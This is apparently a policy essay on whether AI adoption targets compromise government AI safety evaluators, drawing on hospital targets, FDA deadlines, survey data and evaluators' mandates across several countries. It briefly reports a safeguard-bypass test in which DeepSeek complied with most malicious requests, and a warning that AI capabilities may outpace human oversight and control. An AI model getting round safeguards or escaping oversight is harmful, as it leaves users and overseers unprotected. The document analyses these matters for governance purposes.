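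The worst case Bevan and Hood report is from a major hospital's eye clinic, which had a target for new patients' waiting times. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. The hypothetical council that never rechecks its chatbot neglects follow-up in a similar way.

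Bevan and Hood also point to an "audit hole", meaning that nobody systematically checked the figures behind the ratings, even though most of them came from the organisations being assessed. They note that Soviet officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged cheating. A suspicious reader could conclude that British ministers did not look for cheating because they did not want to find it. This part of the hospital story is closest to the worry about AI evaluators, because it concerns the people who should have been checking. But the suspicion about ministers is an inference from motive, since Bevan and Hood cite no document in which officials decided not to look. They also could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

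### The four-hour target saved lives

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) later measured how the four-hour target affected emergency patients. The study covered 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

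The four-hour target covered every hospital in England, and there were no good records from before it began, so researchers could not compare patients treated under it with patients treated without it. Instead, they used the fact that far more patients left the emergency department just before four hours than one would expect. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times of patients who left much earlier or much later, and used it to estimate how long those near the limit would have stayed without the target.

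The target cut the time that affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes on average. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent, and mortality after a year was still about 3 percent lower. Miscoding could not explain this, because it affected under 1 percent of recorded times and the death data came from national records that emergency staff could not change.

The target distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted more patients to the wards, and many of these admissions seem to have been placeholders made to meet the target, since the patients received little extra treatment. Costs over 30 days rose by about 5 percent. But the placeholder admissions do not seem to explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most in the diagnosis groups whose waits fell most. When the wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. In their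 summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the three economists call this evidence strong but not causal.

Their method compares patients with and without the time limit while holding staffing and computer systems constant, so it misses the benefit of any extra doctors that hospitals hired to meet the target. It also covers only emergency patients. If a hospital cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department, as doctors reported in the earlier period, the results would not include any harm to the surgical patients.

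### Why the two cases came out differently

Most of the lives saved were among emergency patients with conditions that respond to rapid treatment, so a doctor who hurried to meet the four-hour target was often also doing what the patient needed. In the eye clinic, new and returning patients competed for the same appointments, but only new patients counted toward the target. The four-hour target also covered a patient's whole time in the emergency department, while the eye clinic's target stopped applying after the first visit.

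The two studies also addressed different questions. Bevan and Hood collected examples of cheating and could not calculate a total effect, while Gruber and colleagues estimated the effect on deaths. Both studies covered the four-hour target, and their findings are compatible. The target led some hospitals to leave patients waiting in ambulances, and it probably also saved lives.

An AI adoption target looks more like the eye clinic's target than the emergency department's. A stroke patient benefits from reaching a doctor sooner, but installing a hiring tool sooner does not make it fairer. The adoption target counts installations and omits later checks, just as the clinic's target omitted follow-up. Faster adoption has a benefit, since wider use can reveal faults that testers missed, but somebody has to be looking for them. A target closer to the emergency department's would measure safety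 work directly, for instance by counting the days between the first report of a dangerous fault and a warning to everyone who uses the system. Officials could manipulate that figure too, such as by logging reports late, but meeting the target honestly would make people safer.

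## The claim that safety evaluation speeds adoption

An AI adoption target does the same kind of harm as the eye clinic's target only if safety evaluation competes with adoption. Some governments argue that evaluation speeds adoption up. The Government of Canada writes, "Citizens, workers, and institutions will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous", and concludes that a country that protects its people "can move faster, not slower". In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, Arvind Gupta similarly argued that rules on privacy and fair use help companies sell AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) applies the idea to business buyers, who can use an independent audit to check a seller's claims.

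The claim that safety evaluation speeds adoption is the strongest objection to the view that adoption targets undermine evaluation. If it is right, a minister who wants more adoption also wants good testers, and rewarding adoption partly rewards evaluation, which could offset any competition between the two tasks (a positive g in the earlier model). The trust argument has four steps.

1. Fear that AI is unsafe stops many firms and people from using it.
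2. Safety evaluation reduces that fear.
3. People and firms that are less afraid start using AI.
4. Governments have no cheaper way to reduce the fear.

Without the last step, a minister could want the public to trust AI and still cut the testing.

### Why firms do not use AI

Canada's strategy contains evidence against its argument. It attributes shallow use of AI to low trust and low literacy, but it also reports that 78 percent of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell. The government calls this "a translation problem" and wants to solve it with practical applications for each industry. Safety tests would not solve it, because they do not show firms how they could use AI.

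The original finding is less encouraging than the government's version. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that 78.1 percent of firms with no plans to use AI in the next year said it was "not relevant" to their goods or services, which may be true for some of them. Far fewer mentioned privacy or security (8.1 percent), immature technology (7.6 percent) or bias (3.2 percent).

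If no firm gave more than one of these three worries as a reason, and excellent safety evaluation led every firm that gave one to plan to use AI, about 27 percent of Canadian businesses would have such plans, less than half of Canada's target. Two-thirds of businesses had no plans to use AI, so the change would add about 13 percent of all businesses to the 14.5 percent that did. This estimate leaves out firms that were unsure about their plans but is otherwise generous.

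Safety concerns seem to matter more to firms that already have a use for AI. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2 percent of businesses used AI in the year to spring 2026, up from 6.1 percent two years earlier. Cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited use at 13.4 percent of businesses, more than any other barrier, and at 30 percent of those with 100 or more employees. The information and culture industry reported these concerns most often and also used AI most. But 40 percent of all businesses said AI was not relevant to them.

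British firms give similar answers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) reports a survey of 3,500 firms in early 2025. One of its headline findings is that firms consider ethical concerns the most significant barrier to AI, but this is true only of the firms that named ethical concerns as a barrier. Multiplying the share of firms that named each barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives a different ranking.

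| Barrier | Firms that named it | Share of those that called it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Safety testing would not settle all of the ethical concerns either, since some firms were worried about jobs. In 100 follow-up interviews, most firms said that their doubts about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed adoption. But one transport firm tried AI cameras meant to detect people and objects near its trucks and stopped the rollout because they were unreliable, so evaluation slowed adoption there for a good reason.

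Surveys can make fear of AI look common or rare depending on which firms they ask. In 2025, only 11.1 percent of firms in the European Union had considered using AI but not adopted it, according to BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Of these firms, 53 percent cited data protection as a reason and 54 percent cited unclear legal consequences, while only 18 percent thought AI would not be useful. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that the share citing data protection had risen from 49 percent a year earlier. Even so, the firms that cited it made up only about 6 percent of all firms.

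Some firms may answer "not relevant" partly because they distrust AI, since a manager who distrusts it has little reason to look for a use for it. The British interviewers found that firms without AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they did not understand how it would work for them. Fear could also become a bigger obstacle as adoption rises and more firms consider using AI. The trust argument may therefore be more accurate at 50 percent adoption than at 20 percent, but fear is not the main obstacle at present.

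### Why people do not use AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. The Canadian government took its low ranking for trust from this study. KPMG, which sells auditing and consulting, paid for part of it, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently. Among employees who never chose to use AI at work, 58 percent said it was not helpful or necessary for their jobs, and 12 percent said they did not trust it. In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15 to 20 percent of this group cited distrust.

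People who trust AI more use it more. The correlation is 0.48, so differences in trust account for about a quarter of the differences in use. But using a tool could also lead people to trust it, and training or income could increase both trust and use.

Changes over time fit the trust argument badly. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while average trust in AI at work fell. Use rose in all of them, including Brazil, where the share of employees who trusted AI at work dropped from 77 to 56 percent. People will use a tool they doubt if it saves them time or if they fear the consequences of not using it, and half of employees felt they would be left behind without AI. Use might have risen faster if trust had held up, but rising trust was clearly not necessary for use to grow.

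### Does evaluation raise trust and use?

Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system, and on average 83 percent agreed. A right to keep one's own data out of the system had the most support, at 86 percent. Checks by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to a state testing institute, had the least, at 74 percent. But it is easy to agree with such a statement, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later used a safer system.

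Some experimental evidence supports the trust argument. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 study in which certification labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The review also covers interviews with American AI auditors, which suggest that users may trust AI less when auditors use many different methods and users know much less than the companies do.

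An experiment on managers provides evidence against the trust argument. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read different proposals for regulating AI. Managers who read about regulation cared more about safety, privacy and bias but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on buying AI software and training staff to use it.

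The two experiments are compatible, because a buyer who sees a label can assume that somebody else has done the checking, while a manager who reads about a proposed law learns that her own firm may have to do it. Some British firms asked for help like the label, a list of approved tools. Publishing test results might therefore encourage adoption even if legal duties discourage it. The study of managers predates ChatGPT and measured their intentions, so its findings may not describe firms today.

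### Trust without better testing

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. The difference between trust and trustworthiness is the weakest point in the argument that safety evaluation speeds adoption by building trust.

People's trust depends heavily on what they believe about safeguards. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust combined the belief that current rules make AI safe with the belief that governments, companies and other institutions will use it in the public interest. Its weight was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for worry about risks. Most people in the survey did not know of any law or policy applying to AI. In Germany, the share who thought the rules adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, even though the EU adopted the AI Act in that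 period. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so the German figures show only that passing a strict law does not by itself reassure the public.

If beliefs matter this much, a minister could raise trust with an advertising campaign or a label that is easy to earn. Canada's planned certification label would be informative if products had to pass hard tests and some failed. If almost every product passed, the label might raise trust just as much at first, because shoppers cannot tell from it how hard the test was.

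Buyers would eventually stop believing a label if they kept seeing labelled products fail. A government that wants adoption therefore has a reason to test for failures that buyers can see. For example, a small British retailer complained that AI often gave customers wrong answers, which caused trouble over refunds.

A single firm is unlikely to notice a rare fault. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot 50 times a week. If the chatbot makes a mistake once in 20 uses, the shop will notice two or three mistakes a week and may cancel its subscription. If a more serious fault appears once in 100,000 uses, the shop will wait 38 years on average to see it. But if a million firms use the chatbot equally often, the fault will occur 26,000 times a year. Only someone who tests the system on a large scale, or collects reports from many firms, is likely to find it.

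Buyers can also miss common harms. A firm that screens job applicants with biased software doesn't see how well the people it rejected would have performed. Other harms fall on outsiders. A dentist choosing a writing assistant has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the kind of danger that AI safety institutes look for. The trust argument is therefore weakest as a reason for ministers to fund some of the institutes' most important work. A disaster could destroy trust in AI everywhere, so a far-sighted government would still pay to prevent one. But a minister who expects to leave office in a few years has to fund that work now and may get none of the credit.

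### The cost of delay

A government could give up the trust argument and still defend less evaluation, on the grounds that slow adoption also leads to lost lives and income. Patients go without a medical tool while evaluators check it. For example, unexpected deaths fell 26 percent with the patient-monitoring system at St. Michael's Hospital, and the Government of Canada says an AI note-taker has let emergency doctors in Alberta see up to 20 percent more patients per shift.

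In an imaginary hospital with 100 unexpected deaths a year, a monitoring system would prevent 26, so delaying it three months for evaluation would mean six or seven more deaths. But the system might also fail on this hospital's patients, and if staff relied on it, 40 people they would otherwise have saved might die before anyone noticed the failure. If the chance of such a failure is 10 percent and the evaluation would catch it half the time, testing saves two lives on average, fewer than are lost to the delay. If the chance is 50 percent and the evaluation would catch it four times out of five, testing saves 16 lives on average and is well worth the delay.

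In general, evaluation before use is worth the delay when

p · d · H > B · T

where p is the chance of a serious fault, d the chance that the evaluation would find it in time, H the harm it would do, B the expected benefit of the system per month and T the length of the delay in months. Loosening a test can therefore be the right decision, and an evaluator who ignores B will be too cautious.

Evaluators rarely know these numbers. Estimating B requires a comparison with what people would use instead, and the hospital's 26 percent is available only because researchers measured deaths. Estimating p and d requires a record of how often earlier tests found or missed serious faults. T should include only the delay that the evaluation causes, because a hospital that is still training its nurses loses no time if the testing happens at the same time. Evaluators also have to decide about each additional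 month of testing separately, since the first month may find most of the faults.

For most businesses, T is probably close to zero. Only 2.2 percent of the Canadian firms with no plans to use AI said that laws prevented or restricted it, and firms that see no use for AI are not waiting for test results. The nearly $200 billion that Canada hopes to gain from AI is therefore a poor argument for testing less. Delay is a stronger argument in medicine, where evaluation often holds up useful tools. In spring 2026, 17.6 percent of Canadian health and social care businesses named regulation as a barrier to using AI.

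Finally, the evaluator needs to know whether anyone could undo a mistake. A hospital can switch off a faulty monitor within a day and limit the harm, so it may be reasonable to test the monitor on a few wards while patients there benefit. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back, and testing after release comes too late to prevent misuse.

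## Who evaluates AI, and who they answer to

An evaluator can catch a dangerous fault before release only if it can examine the model, report what it finds and get someone to act. Premise 3 is that AI evaluators are open to pressure from governments that want more adoption. The evaluators' mandates show whether a government could apply that pressure, but not whether it has. Five questions help compare the evaluators.

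1. Who appoints the evaluator's head? A chief whom a minister can replace has reason to guess what the minister wants.
2. Who funds it? A body that competes for money each year has to explain why it is useful to the people who hold the money.
3. Does its parent body also own the adoption goal?
4. May it publish against the government's wishes?
5. Can it stop anything?

| Evaluator | Who appoints its head | Who funds it | Does its parent body promote AI? | Can it stop a model? |
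|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Ministers and senior officials | Treasury, through the Cabinet Office | Yes | No |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | EU budget | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | Industry department | Federal budget, through the department | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Commerce Department | Congress, through the department | Yes | No |
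| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | A state research institute under the science ministry | Science ministry | Yes | No, but the ministry can order a company to correct a violation |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore) | Minister for digital development | Government | It promotes AI itself | No |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Communist Party and state leadership | Central government | Partly | Yes, for services offered to the public |

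None of these bodies has a legal right to publish a finding that its government wants to suppress. The table omits this fourth question because the answer is the same for all of them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, meaning a division of a ministry, so its staff work for ministers. They often publish test results, but no law would protect them if a minister asked them to withhold a report.

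The UK government said it moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 because of the urgency of transforming the civil service with AI. It wrote that AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the institute would all move "to deliver this step change", and gave no separate reason for moving the institute.

The institute's conflict of interest predates the reorganisation, because the science department had also been responsible for both testing and adoption. Its secretary of state commissioned the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report by the technology investor Matt Clifford that calls on the government to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption". The reorganisation brought the institute closer to the prime minister and his AI Taskforce.

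The same few people have also led the promotion and the testing of AI. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. In Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanks her for building up the institute and for setting up AI Growth Zones, where the state speeds up the building of data centres. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, was appointed to run the taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). A former evaluator who leads adoption work may take test results more seriously than a salesman would. But a tester who hopes for a senior post in Whitehall can also see that the adoption programme offers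 one.

Before the move, the AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year, long-term funding commitments and priority use of the state's AI computers. In October 2026 the Chancellor gave the institute another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of that budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the wider security package partly by saying it "will help drive adoption across businesses and public services".

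This is some evidence that a government that wants adoption will pay for testing. It also gives the institute a reason to worry about its next budget if its findings slow adoption. In the same package, the government accepted up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, and added £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. The state is therefore becoming a beneficiary or part-owner of firms whose models its institute may test.

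### The letter of 29 November

The best evidence that the institute can deliver bad news is a letter it sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they also told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

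Burnham read passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, as the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows, and published the letter that afternoon. An outside body would have struggled to get a warning to Parliament within a day. The directors evidently did not soften their conclusion to suit a government that wants fast adoption.

But the letter does not show that the institute could publish against the government's wishes, because the government wanted it published. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the letter supported his case. The warning was also about future models that might build their successors, not the software civil servants use today, so it did little to hinder the adoption programme. A harder test would be whether the institute could publish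 a finding that a tool was unsafe while the Cabinet Office was rolling it out to every department.

Burnham's response gave the institute no new powers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asks companies to be open about risks and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He will also chair a new cabinet committee that must both "unlock the opportunities of AI" and manage it safely, so the dual mandate now extends to the top of the government.

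### Testing by permission

The institute sees new models before release because companies choose to share them, and the government has so far declined to make testing compulsory. That arrangement briefly failed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

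Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US administration then reversed its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days.

This is the clearest known case of outside interference with the institute's testing. It came from a foreign government with security concerns and had nothing to do with a British adoption goal. This suggests an evaluator without legal powers may be more vulnerable to whoever controls the models than to its own ministers.

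Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on early access and help to build up Britain's AI assurance industry, meaning firms that test AI systems for a fee. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could set requirements for firms that want to test AI for the state, and its free testing software could become the industry standard. They warn against making the institute lead the use of AI in public services. But their plan would also give it a second job, growing the assurance industry, which would make it awkward for the institute to report that the industry's tests were poor.

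### British regulators and the growth duty

Unlike the institute, many British regulators can block products or stop their use. The medicines regulator can keep an AI diagnostic tool off the market, and the Health and Safety Executive can shut down a dangerous machine. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires the regulators it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and in particular to consider the importance of acting only when needed and in proportion. In 2024 the government extended this duty to Ofcom, which enforces online safety rules, including for some chatbots.

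The growth duty is legally very different from an adoption target. It requires regulators to "have regard" to growth, which is a weak instruction in English law. A regulator must consider growth seriously but can still decide that safety matters more. The duty contains no figure and does not mention AI, and it does not apply to the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator.

In the Action Plan of 2025, Clifford cites the growth duty and recommends that ministers tell every regulator to focus on enabling safe AI innovation. He also wants each regulator to report every year on how it has enabled growth driven by AI, with figures such as how long it takes to publish guidance and decide on licences. None of his suggested figures would measure the harms that a regulator prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this situation, in which a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured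 one. Faster decisions are often good for safety too, if the delay came from a backlog. Clifford also asks the government to pay for more AI expertise at regulators, some of which he thinks need it urgently.

If regulators still lack the incentive to promote innovation, the plan suggests a central body with "higher risk tolerance". It could give AI products trial licences that override the industry regulator's rules, and would accept liability for the risks. The body would both promote innovation and have the power to set safety rules aside. Clifford proposes trying it on a small scale first.

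Ministers have been willing to replace the chair of a regulator to promote growth. In January 2025, eight days after Clifford's plan appeared, the government removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, because it wanted the authority to focus more on growth. His replacement as interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The authority does not test AI for safety, so this is only an example of how ministers can use their power to appoint. Still, the heads of other regulators will have noticed the removal, which did not require a numerical target.

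### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's evaluator, the AI Office, has the most power to act against a developer. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models and test the models itself. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can then require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

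The European AI Office sits in the Commission's department for digital policy, known as DG CONNECT, which also runs the programme behind the EU's 75 percent adoption target. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it gave it both safety and innovation work, which separate units handle. The office also helps carry out the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages European firms and public bodies to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve.

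The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it keeps the AI Office inside the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts partly makes up for this, because it can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but an alert makes it harder for officials to say they did not know about the risk. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but others have no equally easy way to challenge a decision not to act against a model.

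### Canada and the United States

Canada's AI Safety Institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department. The department also supports the AI minister, who is responsible for the adoption target. In its strategy, the Government of Canada promises to help "Canadian champions" grow, partly by buying from them. It lists Cohere, which builds large AI models, among the country's leading firms. If the institute tested Cohere's models, it would be testing a company whose success benefits its own department.

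The institute is protected a little because part of its research goes through CIFAR, a charity that funds university scientists, who can publish results that officials would rather not see. These scientists depend on the government for grants, but professors keep their jobs if a grant ends.

Canada debated the same problem earlier, over a bill that died in January 2025. The bill would have created an AI and Data Commissioner, chosen by the industry minister from the department's own officials. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the planned regulator was "deeply embedded within the department". The witness suggested making its head a parliamentary appointment or giving the job to the existing Privacy Commissioner. At the very least, the witness said, the cabinet should make the appointment, which would be "imperfect" but more accountable.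 The new institute has none of these protections, though it also has none of the powers the commissioner would have had.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department's job is to help American business. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the former AI Safety Institute its current name in June 2025, he also told it to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The United States has no adoption target, but CAISI is expected both to evaluate companies' products and to defend their interests abroad.

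CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how hard it is to interpret such a body's results. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority. The numbers may well be right, since outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and check. But the choice of whom to test and what to announce suited the department's commercial goals. A fair check on CAISI would be whether it publishes an equally detailed report when an American model does badly.

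The White House has taken over some decisions about access to AI models without any law giving it that power. It has begun to decide which companies and organisations get the newest models first, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the standard is demanding or whether the government is applying it.

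### South Korea, Singapore and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers both promoting AI and keeping it safe, and makes the science ministry responsible for most of both. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct violations. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's AI Safety Institute, which does the technical testing, is part of a state research institute under the same ministry.

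The ministry's position is most awkward with domestic models. In 2025 it chose five teams, led by firms such as Naver and LG, to build them with state support. It must also set up the safety checks that the national action plan requires for those models, and a bad result would count against a project it chose and paid for. But it can make safety checks a condition of its support, which it could not do with a foreign company. The finance ministry is responsible for the adoption target for manufacturers, so the testers are at least one step removed from that goal.

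Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) combines more of these jobs than any other body discussed here. It subsidises digital tools, including AI, for small firms and publishes figures on their use of AI, which rose from 4.2 percent in 2023 to 14.5 percent in 2024. It also developed AI Verify, a free toolkit for testing AI systems, and in 2025 ran a pilot that matched companies using AI with specialist testers. The country's AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, which gives its researchers some distance from IMDA.

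The risk in IMDA's dual mandate is that it will design tests that firms like. Companies that volunteer for a test want to show customers a good result, so an authority that wants more volunteers has a reason not to make the test too hard. Lax licensing is not a risk, because the tests are voluntary and Singapore has no general AI law.

China separates promoting AI from regulating it more than the others do. The state planning commission (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the industry ministry promote adoption, while the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) controls which generative AI services can open to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. In 2023 the government moved some of the regulator's work on promoting digital services to a new data agency under the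 planning commission.

The regulator's tests show that independence from the adoption goal does not guarantee attention to the dangers that worry safety researchers. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The limit on refusals protects users from a chatbot that is too cautious to be useful.

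The Chinese bodies also influence each other. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Three months later it issued the final rule jointly with six other bodies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry. The final rule only required companies to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted research that did not provide services to the public. Companies had also objected to the draft, and a guarantee of accuracy may have been impossible to meet, so it is unclear how much the planners contributed to the change. Still, being separate does not prevent bodies from compromising when they have to issue a rule together.

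### What evaluators gain and lose by sharing a roof

Testers can benefit from working in the same organisation as the officials who promote AI. They learn early which systems the government plans to buy, and can warn the buyers before they sign a contract. They can also reach ministers quickly, as the British institute's letter shows. Companies may be more willing to share secrets with a body that has the prime minister's support, and the AI Security Institute lists "Backing from No. 10" among its resources. An independent agency on the edge of government could be free to publish, but its reports might go unread.

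The drawback of putting AI promotion and testing under one superior is that this person decides between the two goals in private. If the science ministry wants an AI tool in schools and a separate safety agency objects, their disagreement produces letters, meetings and perhaps a public row. If both teams report to the same director, she can settle it in an afternoon and leave no record. The promoters also usually have more staff, more money and a more popular message. Their goals can shape the testers' work even if nobody orders it, because testers who want to be useful will choose topics their colleagues care about.

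These effects depend on how closely the testers' research relates to the adoption programme. Most of the British institute's research concerns threats such as cyberattacks, the loss of human control and AI that manipulates people. A minister can worry about all of these and still want every hospital to use AI. But the institute also studies how society can stay resilient "as AI is adopted widely across critical sectors". Findings on that subject could lead directly to a slower rollout, so pressure would probably appear there first.

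### Why an adviser's conflict differs from a licensing body's

A licensing body, such as a medicines regulator, decides whether a product may go on sale. Nobody can use the product while the regulator decides, so companies and ministers can measure the delay and blame the regulator. An adoption target would therefore push it to decide sooner or accept weaker evidence. But it is usually protected by a statute, written criteria and a duty to give reasons, so a minister who wants a different decision has to go through a process that leaves a record.

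An adviser such as the British institute does not delay AI adoption, so a minister with a target has little reason to hurry it. The pressure falls instead on what it studies and publishes, and dropping a topic leaves much less evidence than lowering a legal standard.

An adviser also needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, and this can keep even a sincere one quiet. Suppose an institute tests six models a year from one company and finds five serious faults in each, all of which the company quietly fixes. The institute then finds another fault, which the company refuses to fix. Publishing it would warn the company's customers, which the institute considers as valuable as fixing four of the others. But there is a 20 percent chance that the company would take offense and share no models for a year. The expected loss from publishing is 20 percent of 30 fixes, or six, so the institute does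 more good by staying silent. If the law required the company to share its models, that risk would disappear and the institute should publish.

The company's reaction matters here even if the government's adoption goal plays no part. But if ministers also disliked the report, the institute could lose part of its budget as well as its access to the company's models by publishing it. A legal power to demand models would secure its access but not its budget, which would need separate protection.

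The EU's AI Office does not license models before release but can act against them afterwards. The easiest mistake for its officials is not opening a case, because they rarely have to explain a decision to wait, whereas they would have to defend recalling a popular model in court and to every business that relied on it. The more firms in the EU adopt a model, the more disruption a recall would cause. Successful adoption would therefore make recall, the office's strongest power, harder to use, even if nobody in the Commission ever mentioned the adoption target.

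## Drug regulation: what review deadlines did to safety

AI evaluators are too new for anyone to have measured how pressure affects the quality of their work, but drug regulators have a longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold, has had review deadlines since 1992, and researchers have compared the drugs it approved close to a deadline with the rest.

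### Fees in exchange for speed

Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and companies and patients' groups complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay a fee when they apply for approval. The FDA uses the money to hire more reviewers and in return aims to decide nine out of ten applications on time. "Priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments or treat a disease that has none, have a six-month deadline. Other drugs had 12 months until 1997, when Congress cut this to 10, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics warned that the fees would make the FDA depend on the companies whose products it judges.

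The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average is longer than the deadline because the FDA can meet the deadline by asking for more evidence, which means the company has to apply again.

No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, but the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and repeatedly missing deadlines would put renewal at risk. The FDA has come to depend on the fees. In 2006 they supplied 42.5 percent of its drug centre's budget, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. By 2014 they paid for more than 60 percent of the centre's spending on drug reviews, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a consumer newsletter.

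A review deadline puts more direct pressure on an evaluator than an adoption target does, because each product has its own date and the evaluator's funding is at stake. But a deadline is more neutral about the outcome, since the FDA can meet it by rejecting a drug, whereas a rejection does not help a minister meet an adoption target. The nearest equivalent in AI is a promise to install a system by a certain date, which can leave evaluators with less time and tempt them to lower their standards.

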